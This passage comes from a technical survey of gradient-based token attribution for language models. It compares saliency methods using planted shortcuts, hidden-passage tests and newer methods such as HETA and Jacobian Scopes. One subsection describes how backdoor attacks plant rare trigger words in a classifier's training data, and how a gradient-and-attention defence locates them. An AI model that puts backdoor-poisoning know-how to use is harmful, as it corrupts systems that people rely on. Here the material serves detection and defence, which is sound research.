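| Without the flattened softmax | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Without the constant scale factor | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Without the halving | 0.52 | 0.32 |

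The Qwen model did better without the flattened softmax on five of the six data sets. The constant scale factor made a much bigger difference, which fits the earlier suggestion that normalisation layers are one reason gradient times input performs badly on text.

Edin and colleagues admit that flattening the softmax is a naive solution. It assumes that a change to the input always affects all the interacting attention scores together, which may not be true. If a change affects only one of them, the ordinary gradient works better.

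### Does it matter in present-day models?

In January 2025, a commenter on the forum LessWrong raised this question under Apollo Research's post *attribution based parameter decomposition*. The post's method splits a network's parameters into separate mechanisms and uses gradients to estimate which mechanisms matter for each input. The commenter had considered a similar approach but worried that gradients predictably fail when a softmax is saturated. It seemed backwards to the commenter to ignore what a network has learned to do reliably, since this is presumably among the most important structure in the network.

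Danielle Ensign replied that, in practice, gradient scores were almost identical to ablation effects, especially with integrated gradients. Ensign also asked whether saturation arises in modern language models. The commenter pointed to the work on AtP* but did not know how often the problem occurs. Apollo's researchers had tried ablating mechanisms one by one and had seen little difference, mostly on a small hand-built model. They still expected plain gradients to fall short on larger models.

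Ensign's main comparison used Mamba, a language model design without softmax attention, so it can't show that saturated attention is harmless. Ensign reported similar results for transformers, which do use softmax attention. But agreement with single ablations would not rule out redundancy, because both methods give zero when evidence is redundant.

The best evidence of the problem is the misranked queries and keys in Pythia-12B and a count by Edin and colleagues. They took the most influential 1% of attention weights and counted the cases where several tokens each had a weight above 0.01 and nearly the same effect on the output. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and data set. In these cases, removing the two largest attention scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

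The count is hard to interpret without a total. A model with 500 heads computes 50,000 sets of attention weights for a text of 100 tokens, so even 1,200 cases could be a small share. The researchers also chose their thresholds to get a countable set of examples.

Other evidence suggests that saturated attention is a smaller problem. Plain AtP already found important components with less compute than its competitors, so saturation probably doesn't ruin most of its estimates. Removing GIM's change to attention reduces its performance only slightly. Matthew Shinkle studied plateaus, stretches where a model's output barely changes as one moves an internal vector from one value to another. Softmax attention can produce plateaus in constructed examples, but Shinkle did not find that it caused the plateaus in real models.

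Saturated and redundant attention therefore occurs in real language models and makes gradient scores miss some influential components, but it does not seem to be the main source of error in those scores. The models in these experiments had at most 12 billion parameters, so this may not hold for the much larger models that companies now deploy.

### When redundant parts have large gradients

Redundancy can also distort a comparison in the opposite direction. In the preprint *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on longer lists. Each network had four layers, each with four attention heads and one feed-forward block, for a total of 20 components.

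For each component, Ye computed the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the component's weights, not the input tokens, and adjusted it for the number of weights. The calculation left out the weights that produce queries and keys. Ye then replaced each component's output with its average and measured how much accuracy fell.

The rank correlation between the gradient norm and the fall in accuracy averaged 0.72 for reversal but 0.27 for sorting. Across the ten sorting networks, it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing outputs with zeros instead of averages gave similar correlations of 0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting.

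Ye calls components with large gradients but little effect when ablated "Gradient Bloats", and those with small gradients but a large effect "Hidden Heroes". In the sorting networks, the Bloats were mostly in the first two layers and the Heroes mostly in the last. Layer position alone may explain part of this pattern, because the average gradient norm of the attention heads was about three times as large in the second layer as in the last.

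Ablating the Bloats in the sorting networks one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. Ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points, and in two networks accuracy fell to zero. The networks had about 3.5 of these heads each, so the separate losses add up to roughly 11 points, and the joint loss is about four times that. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the separate results predict, but that figure compares it with the loss from a single head.

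Redundancy made the gradients zero in the two-input example, but these redundant heads have large gradients. The two results are compatible because the networks often failed on the longer lists and their loss had not flattened. Ye hypothesizes that every head in a redundant group receives a gradient, even though the network could do without any one of them.

The joint result also casts doubt on how Ye judged the gradients. The correlation of 0.27 compares them with the effects of separate ablations, which made the Bloats look unimportant. When Ye removed the two most extreme components of each kind from the sorting networks, accuracy fell by 25.4 points for the Bloats and 13.9 for the Heroes, though the results varied widely between networks. For sorting, the large gradients may have been a better guide than the separate ablations to what the network needed. In the reversal networks, accuracy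 fell more for the Heroes (36.4 points) than for the Bloats (10.1), so there the gradients did miss components that mattered.

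## Planted shortcuts where the unsigned norm does best

Saliency methods can give the same word opposite rankings. When a BERT classifier labelled the sentiment of one film-review sentence, "eastwood" scored highest of all the tokens by L2 gradient norm, lowest by gradient times input and LIME, and in the middle by integrated gradients. The correct ranking was unknown because nobody knew which words the classifier relied on.

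In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Jasmijn Bastings, Sebastian Ebert and colleagues at Google trained classifiers to rely on tokens they had planted, so they knew which tokens a saliency method should find. Their results are the strongest evidence in favour of the gradient norm.

The planted tokens imitate a fault of real classifiers. For example, BERT models trained on IMDb film reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A developer looking for such a shortcut needs a method that ranks the responsible tokens highest.

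### How the test works

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a rule by which certain artificial tokens determine the label.
2. Copy random texts from a real data set, insert the tokens at random positions, and label each copy by the rule, whatever the text says. Add the copies to the original data, which makes the data set 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another, the control, on the original data.
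4. Test both classifiers on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
5. Score the tokens in these texts with each saliency method, and check whether the planted tokens come first.

Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of rule to link special tokens to labels. In the single-token rule, "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1. In the token-in-context rule, "#0" and "#1" count only if a third special token also appears. In the ordered-pair rule, both tokens appear and the first determines the label, so "#0 … #1" means class 0 and "#1 … #0" means class 1. For the two-token rules, they also inserted one of the special tokens alone into some of the original texts without changing the label, which taught the classifiers that a lone token does not determine the label.

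They applied each rule to SST-2, IMDb reviews (which are about ten times as long), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. For each of the nine combinations, they trained BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and had about 5 million.

The classifiers trained on mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of the new texts correctly in every setting, so they had learned the rule. Nothing else in the texts predicted the label, since the controls got only 50% right, the result of guessing. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

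A planted label matches the original about half the time by chance, and in those texts the other words could also have supported the prediction. The researchers therefore repeated the test with labels that always contradicted the originals, and got very similar results.

### What each method found

The main measure is precision, the share of planted tokens that a method ranks at the top. A single planted token must rank first. For a two-token rule, a method gets a full score if both tokens are in its top two and 0.5 if only one is. A random ranking scores 0.10 or less.

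In the table, integrated gradients use the mask token as the baseline and differentiate the logit, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| Data and rule | BERT, norm | BERT, gradient times input | BERT, integrated gradients | BERT, LIME | LSTM, norm (L2) | LSTM, gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| SST-2, context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
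| SST-2, ordered | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| IMDb, single | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IMDb, context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| IMDb, ordered | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Toxicity, single | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Toxicity, ordered | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

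On BERT, both the L1 and L2 norms scored between 0.87 and 1.00. The researchers also measured how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. For the norm on BERT, this average rounded to 2 for every two-token rule, which is the best possible result.

Gradient times input did badly on BERT, perhaps largely because it gave the planted token the wrong sign. The test ranks tokens by signed score, from most positive to most negative, so a planted token with a large negative score ends up at the bottom. On SST-2 with a single planted token, the method ranked that token first in 29% of the texts, yet its average rank was 17. Its average rank in the other 71% must then have been about 23 or 24, in texts of roughly 20 tokens, or a little more because BERT splits some words. This suggests that the token was usually either first or close to last.

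The single-token IMDb figures show the same pattern. Ranking by absolute value would probably have found many more of the tokens, just as dropping the sign improved gradient times input in Madsen and colleagues' masking test.

The results for integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. On BERT, precision ranged from 0.47 to 0.99 with the mask token and from 0.14 to 0.79 with the padding token, which fills up short texts. With zero vectors as the baseline, integrated gradients matched gradient times input to two decimal places in all nine settings. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 rarely made much difference.

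Bastings and colleagues report the match without explaining it, but normalisation is a likely cause. If the path shrinks the vectors that BERT normalises before its first layer, the output stays flat until the vectors are close to zero, as with ModernBERT. At half the original size, every gradient then points in the same direction as at full size and is twice as long. Averaging along the path multiplies all the tokens' scores by the same number, so their ranking doesn't change.

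On the LSTM, the norm did much worse. It found single tokens in film reviews almost every time, but it scored only about 0.5 in the six two-token settings. For an ordered pair in IMDb reviews, the lower-ranked token was 50th on average, so the norm typically found one token and missed the other. It also scored only 0.37 for single tokens in Wikipedia comments, although their average rank was 2, so its misses there were usually narrow. Gradient times input beat the norm in seven of the nine settings.

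The researchers suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because its residual connections add a layer's input to its output, giving the gradient a more direct route back. They did not test this explanation. The tutorial for the Learning Interpretability Tool also distinguishes between the two designs, and relies little on gradient times input because the classifier in its example is not an LSTM.

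### Logits and probabilities

The norms gave the same results whether the researchers differentiated the logit or the probability. The researchers don't explain why, but the likely reason is that the sigmoid's factor, p(1 − p), is the same for every token in a text and so cannot change their ranking.

Integrated gradients combine gradients from points where p differs, so the factor no longer cancels, and the choice between logit and probability affected the results. For the single-token shortcut in Wikipedia comments, with the mask baseline, switching from the logit to the probability lowered BERT's precision from 0.69 to 0.27.

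This explanation does not quite account for the results when the researchers averaged the entries of each gradient instead of taking a norm. Precision on BERT then differed by up to 0.04 between logits and probabilities. A shared positive factor should preserve the ranking by average too, so something else must have differed slightly between the two calculations.

### The dispute over a 12% result

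Gradients had seemed almost useless for this task in an earlier experiment. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, added the word "dragon" to positive film reviews and "lizard" to negative ones, in 30% of the training examples. They then scored the words for a BERT classifier. Gradients ranked the planted word first in only 12.1% of cases, and integrated gradients in 13.5%. Their own method, which looks for words common to influential training examples, found it in up to 99%.

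They had averaged the entries of each gradient because an average, unlike the L2 norm, can distinguish positive from negative influence. Bastings and colleagues attribute the poor result to this choice. In their own experiments on BERT, averaging scored only 0.34 to 0.46 at locating the shortcuts, while the norm was nearly perfect. This fits the earlier point that such an average has no particular meaning for a word.

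Averaging is probably not the whole explanation. With a single planted token in SST-2, averaging scored 0.41 in the newer experiments, more than three times the 12.1% it is supposed to explain.

The design of the earlier experiment suggests another cause. Pezeshkpour and colleagues added "dragon" to reviews that were already positive, so the classifier could rely on the planted word, the review's own words or both. If it relied on "wonderful", ranking "wonderful" first was correct. The newer test rules this out by setting the label regardless of the text and comparing the classifier with a control.

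Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring shortcut, the numerical ratings in IMDb reviews. Inverting the rating, for example from 8 to 2, changed the predicted label in 34% of the test reviews, so the classifier used the ratings. A number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-scoring tokens in 64% of the reviews with averaged gradients and in 78% with integrated gradients. Averaged gradients can therefore be useful on real text, but this experiment did not include the norm.

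### Do these results answer the two criticisms?

The lack of a sign does not lower the norm's precision in this test, because every planted token belongs to a pattern that favours the predicted label, and precision depends only on where the tokens are. Suppose the rule were instead a majority vote, and a text contained "#1" twice and "#0" once. A norm that ranked these three tokens first would have perfect precision, but its scores would not show that "#0" opposed the prediction.

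The signed methods can lose points for a wrong sign, which is fair because a wrong sign would also mislead a user. But the norm has no sign to get wrong, and this may explain part of its large lead over gradient times input on BERT.

Softmax saturation does not affect the result either, because the test compares tokens only within one text. A flattened logit could have changed the ranking, so the norm's precision on BERT is evidence that flattening did not hide the planted tokens, even though the classifiers had learned the rules almost perfectly.

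The evidence for the LSTM is mixed. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline should help if the logit has flattened. Their precision was higher than that of gradient times input on IMDb with a token in context (0.67 versus 0.35), but lower on SST-2 with an ordered pair (0.83 versus 0.92).

The test also leaves out redundant evidence, the case in which flattening is hardest to detect. Each text contains one copy of the shortcut, and removing any planted token breaks it. If a text contained "#1" twice and either copy were enough, both could have a gradient close to zero, like the two mentions of Tuesday in the earlier example.

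Precision also can't show how often the norm produces false alarms, because it covers only texts with the complete shortcut. A lone "#0" in an ordinary review has no bearing on the label, but the classifier still has to detect it because adding "#1" would complete an ordered pair. The norm might rank the lone token first because the model is sensitive to it.

All the figures come from a single training run of each classifier, on English texts with two possible labels. A developer who suspects that a BERT classifier relies on a particular token or pair of tokens still has good reason to start with the norm. The developer then needs a second step, such as removing those tokens, to find out whether they support or oppose the label.

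### Finding the trigger of a backdoor

Some shortcuts are deliberate. In a typical backdoor attack, someone adds a rare word such as "cf" to some of a model's training texts and gives those texts the same wrong label. The trained model works normally until a text contains the word, and then it predicts the attacker's label. A defender who finds the word can disable the backdoor, so the main goal is to locate it.

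*Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) describes a defence that combines the gradient norm with attention to find such words while the model is in use.

1. Add up the attention that each token receives, averaged over all the model's attention heads, and subtract the mean for the text.
2. Take the L2 norm of the gradient of the predicted class's logit for each token, and divide it by the mean norm for the text.
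3. Multiply the two numbers. The highest product in the text is the text's anomaly score.
4. If this score exceeds a threshold, change or insert one or two characters in the most suspicious tokens and classify the text again.

The defence applies one threshold to different texts, so shrinkage shared by all the gradients in a text could distort the comparison. Dividing by the text's mean cancels this shrinkage. The missing sign does little harm because the model classifies the altered text again, and the new prediction shows the token's effect.

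For most models, Das and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of clean texts, so the defence also alters about 5% of harmless texts. For ALBERT, a compact version of BERT, they used the 65th percentile, so the defence alters about 35% of them.

On BERT, the defence reduced the success rate of all three attacks to zero on all three data sets, while accuracy on clean texts stayed between about 91% and 95%. Retraining the model on clean data, a standard defence, left success rates above 80%.

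The defence worked less well on some other models. One attack on DeBERTa, a later model of the same family, still succeeded 48.5% of the time on news articles, and two attacks on RoBERTa succeeded about a quarter of the time. The defence beat the best alternative in 11 of the 18 settings with these two models.

The researchers also tried triggers of several words. With "a crimson echo", most of the anomaly score fell on "crimson", and the defence cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5.8%. Finding one token is enough if damaging it breaks the whole trigger, so a precision of 0.5 on a two-token shortcut, which the norm achieved on the LSTM, could be good enough.

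These results come from a score that combines gradients with attention, so they do not measure the norm alone. In a comparison on news articles with three models and two attacks, the combined score reduced the attacks' success rate more than either gradients or attention alone. The main tests used triggers made of particular words. Other known attacks use a sentence structure or a writing style as the trigger, so there may be no single token to find.

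### Decoder language models

BERT reads a whole text at once and is mainly useful for analysing it. Most large language models are decoders, which generate text one token at a time. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) reports that these models, too, readily use shortcuts in a prompt's examples. It located the shortcut words by masking tokens and examining attention, so it does not test the gradient norm.

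Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) ran a closer counterpart to the planted-token test in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* They planted a decisive example in the prompt instead of a token in the training data. In one task, most examples turn "aa" into "aaaa", which could mean either adding two letters or doubling the number of letters. A single example that turns "vvv" into "vvvvv" shows that the rule is to add two letters. The model must then apply the rule to "i".

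The researchers used five tasks of this kind and a simpler memory task, with 360 questions each. They fine-tuned six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on the tasks, then tested them and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly. They scored each example by adding up its tokens' scores, then checked whether the decisive example ranked first or in the top two. Adding up norms can favour longer examples, because no negative scores offset the positive ones.

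The gradient norm tended to do best among the gradient methods, and integrated gradients did worst in all six tasks. This agrees with the BERT results. But removing each example in turn generally did better than any gradient method. Every method had trouble in three tasks that depended on particular words, grammar or capital letters. The gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. On the smallest Gemma model, they did as well or better as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100.

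It is less certain here which example mattered than in the planted-token test. When Ye and colleagues removed the decisive example from one task's prompts, the smallest Gemma model still answered 98% of the questions correctly when the rule was to copy the letter in a certain position, but only 0.5% when the rule was to pick the odd letter out. The model was following the first rule by default, which put its overall accuracy close to 50%, about what guessing would give. It may not have needed the decisive example in questions where that rule was right, so a low score for the example is not necessarily a mistake.

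*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper on how language models explain their own answers, raises the same problem more generally. A large model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, and unnatural inputs can themselves change its behaviour, for example by making it refuse to answer. A planted-token test for these models would need a check like the one with the controls, applied to each rule or label separately so that a model giving a default answer is not mistaken for one that is guessing.

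## Finding the relevant passage in a long prompt

The planted-token tests on BERT used fairly short texts. Prompts for large language models can contain thousands of tokens, and a single sentence may determine the answer. A hidden-passage test, or needle-in-a-haystack test, places such a sentence in irrelevant text and checks whether a saliency method identifies it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, built each prompt from general instructions, a long irrelevant text containing a secret message, and a question about the message. In their example, an essay about a weekend on an island contains the sentence 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"', and the prompt ends by asking for the password. The researchers checked that the model answered correctly, then scored every input token's influence on "Yin".

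The hit ratio is the share of the total score that falls on the instructions, the message and the question; the rest falls on irrelevant text. The tests used a Llama 2 model and a Mistral model with seven billion parameters each, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The prompts had 1,000 to 10,000 tokens (up to 4,000 for Llama 2), and the position of the message varied.

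The table gives the hit ratios for Mistral in percent. It omits a seventh method, attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights from layer to layer and was tested only on Llama 2.

| Method | What it uses | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | nothing | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | gradient of the answer's probability | 10.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
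| Gradient times input | the same gradient and the embedding | 13.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| TDD | predictions read from hidden states | 13.3 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| TokenSHAP | outputs for random subsets of tokens | 15.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| AtMan | effect of altering attention to a token | 20.2 | 13.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 | attention weights, calibrated by ablation | 20.4 | 14.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 |

The two gradient methods did worst at almost every prompt length on all three models. At 10,000 tokens, the gradient norm assigned almost 99% of its total score to irrelevant text. On Llama 2 with 4,000 tokens, gradient times input did slightly worse than assigning equal scores.

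### How much of the drop comes from length

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods become less accurate as prompts grow, but the hit ratio would fall even if a method stayed equally good at telling relevant tokens from irrelevant ones, because more irrelevant tokens would share the score. The row of equal scores implies that about 72 tokens of each Mistral prompt are relevant. If a method always gave a relevant token twice the score of an irrelevant one, its hit ratio would be 13.4% for 1,000 tokens and 1.4% for 10,000.

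Dividing each hit ratio by the hit ratio of equal scores removes most of this effect. For the gradient norm on Mistral, the result is 1.4 at 1,000 tokens and 1.6 at 10,000, so the norm was about as weak on short prompts as on long ones. For AT2, it rises from 2.8 to 7.8. On Llama 2, the gradient norm's result fell from 2.2 at 2,000 tokens to 1.2 at 4,000, but 4,000 tokens is close to the longest prompt the model accepts.

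A method can also have a low hit ratio even if it ranks the tokens perfectly. If "Yin" scored 47 times as much as every other token in a 10,000-token prompt, a user would find it immediately, yet the hit ratio would be 1.2%, the same as the gradient norm's. The planted-token tests on BERT measured ranking, so the norm's success there does not contradict its low hit ratios here. A high hit ratio can be just as misleading, because a method that put its whole score on the last word of the question would get 100% without finding the message.

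A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues does test ranking. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and checked whether a model could still answer questions about the documents. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-14B, in percent.

| Ranking by | 50% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 45.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Gradient norm | 79.6 | 41.0 | 10.1 |
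| Gradient times input | 79.3 | 41.2 | 9.8 |
| AT2 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |

The gradient norm therefore identifies the tokens the model needs well enough to discard half of a document, but it is much worse than AT2 at picking out the few tokens that matter most.

### Sign, saturation or noise?

Each prompt contains only one password, so the missing sign cannot obscure the message by confusing support with opposition. It can still affect the hit ratio, because small errors on thousands of irrelevant tokens add up when all scores are positive, whereas signed errors would partly cancel. Gradient times input has a sign and did about as badly, but the paper does not explain how it converted negative scores into shares of a total, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the sign.

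Softmax saturation is an unlikely cause. The researchers differentiated the answer's probability but then divided the scores by their sum, which cancels the shared factor. That factor does not affect the ranking in the second experiment either. Rounding could still distort the gradients when the answer is almost certain.

The logit may still have flattened, or the attention may have saturated. If an attention head puts nearly all its weight on "Yin", the words in the question that led it there may have tiny gradients, as the last "Ann" did in the cat example. Testing this would require a method such as integrated gradients or GIM, and the comparison includes neither.

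Noise and prompt format are also plausible causes. Zhang and colleagues show a map in which much of the score falls on punctuation and common words such as "the", and they argue that the methods give high scores to tokens that receive a lot of attention, even when those tokens don't determine the answer. But the map comes from AT2, so it is weak evidence about gradients.

Some of the gradient norm's apparent error may reflect real sensitivity. The model has to distinguish the password from every other word, and a small change that made a word in the essay look more like a password could lower the probability of "Yin". The norm measures the largest effect that a small change to the word could have, so a nonzero score is correct even if deleting the word would change nothing.

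### Learning how much attention each token needs

To motivate a repair, Zhang and colleagues gave a model three conflicting passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model preferred "Yin". As they increased a bias added to the second message's attention scores, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model changed its answer.

Their method, attention bias optimization (ABO), learns a bias αᵢ for each input token. Every attention head in every layer adds this number to the token's attention score before the softmax. An optimiser adjusts the biases to minimise

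−log p(answer) + λ Σ σ(αᵢ)

where σ is the sigmoid and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large biases. The learned biases serve as the saliency scores. Unlike a gradient, they reflect changes in attention large enough to leave a flat region.

On Mistral, ABO's hit ratio was 45.3% for 1,000-token prompts and 15.4% for 10,000-token prompts, compared with 20.4% and 5.6% for AT2. But in the longest prompts, about 85% of ABO's score still went to irrelevant text.

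The penalty may account for part of this lead, because it discourages spreading the score over many tokens. Making scores more uneven raises the hit ratio even when the ranking stays the same. In the earlier example, where relevant tokens score 2 and irrelevant tokens score 1, squaring the scores raises the hit ratio from 13.4% to 23.7% at 1,000 tokens. The document experiment is better evidence for ABO because it depends only on the ranking. With 95% of the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2% of the questions correctly using ABO's ranking, compared with 36.2% using AT2's.

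ABO's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. It runs for a maximum of 50 to 200 optimisation steps per prompt, depending on the prompt's length, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass. A gradient norm needs only one of each in total. The paper's introduction describes the scores as requiring little computation, but the paper lists the greater computation needed at large scale among its limitations.

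The results also vary between runs, which Zhang and colleagues link to the irregular shape of the quantity being optimised. The penalty also leaves the formula without a minimum, because lowering every bias by the same amount reduces the penalty without changing the attention weights. The final scores must therefore depend partly on the random starting values and on when the optimiser stops.

### Adding second derivatives

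Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, blame curvature for the errors of gradient methods. Let f be the log-probability of the target token, x the actual embeddings and x′ the embeddings after masking some tokens. Write d for x − x′ and g for the gradient at x′. Then

f(x) − f(x′) = g · d + ½ dᵀHd

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between x′ and x. The error of the first-order estimate g · d is therefore half the absolute value of dᵀHd, which is at most

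½ ‖H‖ ‖d‖²

where ‖H‖ is the largest curvature in any direction. The same bound holds, with a different intermediate point, if one takes the gradient at the actual input.

The paper also claims a minimum error whenever all the curvatures exceed some size, but this fails when they have opposite signs. If the curvatures in two directions are 2 and −2, and d is (1, 1), the claimed minimum is 2, but the two terms cancel and the actual error is zero.

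This analysis applies to signed estimates such as gradient times input, because a norm does not predict the effect of a particular change. The analysis also requires the curvature at an unknown point along the path of the change, whereas HETA measures curvature at the input itself. For the earlier function 1 − exp(−5x), the first-order estimate at x = 1 is far too small. The curvature that accounts for the error has a size of 1.92 and occurs at about x = 0.51. At the input, the curvature is only 0.17 in size, so a second-order correction there would remove less than a tenth of the error.

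HETA does not rely on curvature alone. The score of token i is

Mᵢ (½ Sᵢ + ½ Iᵢ)

- Mᵢ is the token's share of the information that flows to the target through attention, estimated from attention weights and value vectors.
- Sᵢ measures curvature. The method multiplies the Hessian by random vectors, which avoids storing the whole matrix.
- Iᵢ is the change in the predicted distribution when the token is masked.

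None of these numbers can be negative, so HETA doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the output either, and its formula leaves out the gradient itself. As written, the estimator for Sᵢ uses only the second derivatives within one token's embedding, not those that link different tokens. In the example with two mentions of Tuesday, Sᵢ would be zero because the output is flat around the input, and Iᵢ would be zero because masking one mention doesn't change the output.

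In one experiment, Pramanik and colleagues replaced the internal signals from individual tokens to the target and measured how far the target's log-probability fell. On GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between a method's scores and these drops was 0.78 for HETA and 0.41 for token gradients. Among the ten tokens each method scored highest, 12% of those chosen by HETA had almost no effect, compared with 35% of those chosen by token gradients. The results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model were similar. They attribute the weak gradient results to flat regions and the linear approximation, but they do not measure either one or specify whether the token gradients were norms or signed scores.

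Tests with parts of HETA removed suggest that curvature explains only part of its lead over integrated gradients. The researchers replaced the answer in the text with a plausible alternative, then deleted tokens in the order of their scores. The effect, averaged over four models, was 0.63 for full HETA, 0.53 without the curvature term and 0.32 for integrated gradients, so about two-thirds of the lead remains without curvature. Removing the masking term instead lowered the result to 0.49, and removing the attention term lowered it to 0.45.

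Pramanik and colleagues also ran a test similar to the hidden-passage test, using 2,000 prompts that each join part of a story to a science passage containing the answer. Their measure is the share of the score that falls on the words supporting the answer, minus the share that falls on the story. If scores are never negative, this difference must lie between −1 and 1, but they report 4.80 for HETA on GPT-J. The published figures therefore cannot follow the stated definition, so HETA's reported lead over integrated gradients, which scored −0.34, is hard to interpret.

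HETA is slower and uses more memory than simpler methods, according to its paper. The reported time on GPT-J is 455 seconds for 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens and 1,230 seconds for prompts of 2,048 tokens. Splitting the long prompts into overlapping windows and simplifying the Hessian reduces their time to 580 seconds, with slightly worse results.

These times look too short for the procedure in the paper. Masking every token in turn takes 512,000 forward passes for the shorter prompts, or more than 1,100 per second. At roughly six trillion operations per pass, that is over 20 times the peak speed of the single A100 processor used in the experiment. Reusing calculations for the tokens before each mask would save only about half the work. The paper also gives the same 455 seconds for prompts twice as long. Unless the software uses a shortcut the paper does not describe, the true times are much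 longer.

### Changing the output instead

Keeping the gradient norm and changing which output is differentiated takes less compute. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) start from y, the model's final hidden state, which a matrix turns into logits. They choose a direction v, differentiate v · y with respect to each token's embedding, and take the L2 norm of the gradient. All three versions of their method are therefore unsigned.

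- Semantic Scope differentiates the target token's logit, so it is the ordinary gradient norm.
- Temperature Scope differentiates the length of y. A longer y spreads the logits further apart and makes the prediction more confident.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y alters the predicted distribution most.

With only two possible next tokens, Fisher Scope's direction is the difference between the vectors that produce their logits, so it ranks the input tokens exactly as the log-odds gradient does. With a full vocabulary, the direction still depends only on differences between logits. Its length is fixed, which removes the factor that approaches zero at high confidence.

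Liu and colleagues tested six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with one to four billion parameters on two tasks. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage from clues in earlier sentences, and in the other task it translates German to English. The researchers replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the fall in the correct token's log-probability. The table shows the average fall for the larger model of each family, and a larger fall is better.

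| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Llama 3.2 3B, translation | Qwen 2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Qwen 2.5 3B, translation | Gemma 3 4B, LAMBADA | Gemma 3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.61 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| Gradient times input | 1.12 | 0.77 | 1.39 | 1.11 | 1.70 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 0.78 | 1.34 | 1.01 | 1.78 | 1.06 |
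| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 0.76 | 1.55 | 1.20 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 1.20 |

Across all six models, the best Scope significantly beat the best existing method in 10 of the 12 comparisons. This comparison slightly favours the Scopes, because there were three Scopes to choose from but only two gradient baselines. It also counts the ordinary gradient norm as a Scope.

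Fisher Scope beat the ordinary gradient norm in all 12 settings, though often by a small margin. Both scores are unsigned and computed at a single point, so the improvement must come from the choice of output. This is direct evidence that the raw logit can be a poor choice even for ranking tokens within one input.

The ordinary norm beat gradient times input in six settings and lost in the other six. Methods score higher on this test when they remove tokens that support the correct answer, so a reliable sign should have helped. The norm also beat integrated gradients in seven settings, which gives little support to the idea that a flattened logit was the main problem. On the Qwen models, integrated gradients and gradient times input differed by at most 0.01, so averaging along the path made almost no difference. But the path had only 20 points, which may have been too few to capture a sharp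 rise.

Integrated gradients clearly performed best on translation with the four-billion-parameter Gemma model. Liu and colleagues suggest that this model's mixture of local and global attention affects its gradients, but they did not test the idea.

The Scopes need only one backward pass, which in one example took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. The Scopes can give tokens high scores for reasons unrelated to their content. When a Llama model continued a random series of numbers, Temperature Scope gave high scores to some of the earliest ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, early tokens that a model attends to heavily whatever they contain. In the hidden-passage test, such tokens would belong to the opening instructions and count as hits.

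## Weighting reasoning tokens by the gradient of the answer

A reasoning model works through a problem step by step, in a text called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. The chain is part of the input from which the model produces the answer, so the gradient of the answer's log-probability can score each token in the chain. Researchers have used these scores to decide which reasoning tokens to weight most heavily in training and which to delete.

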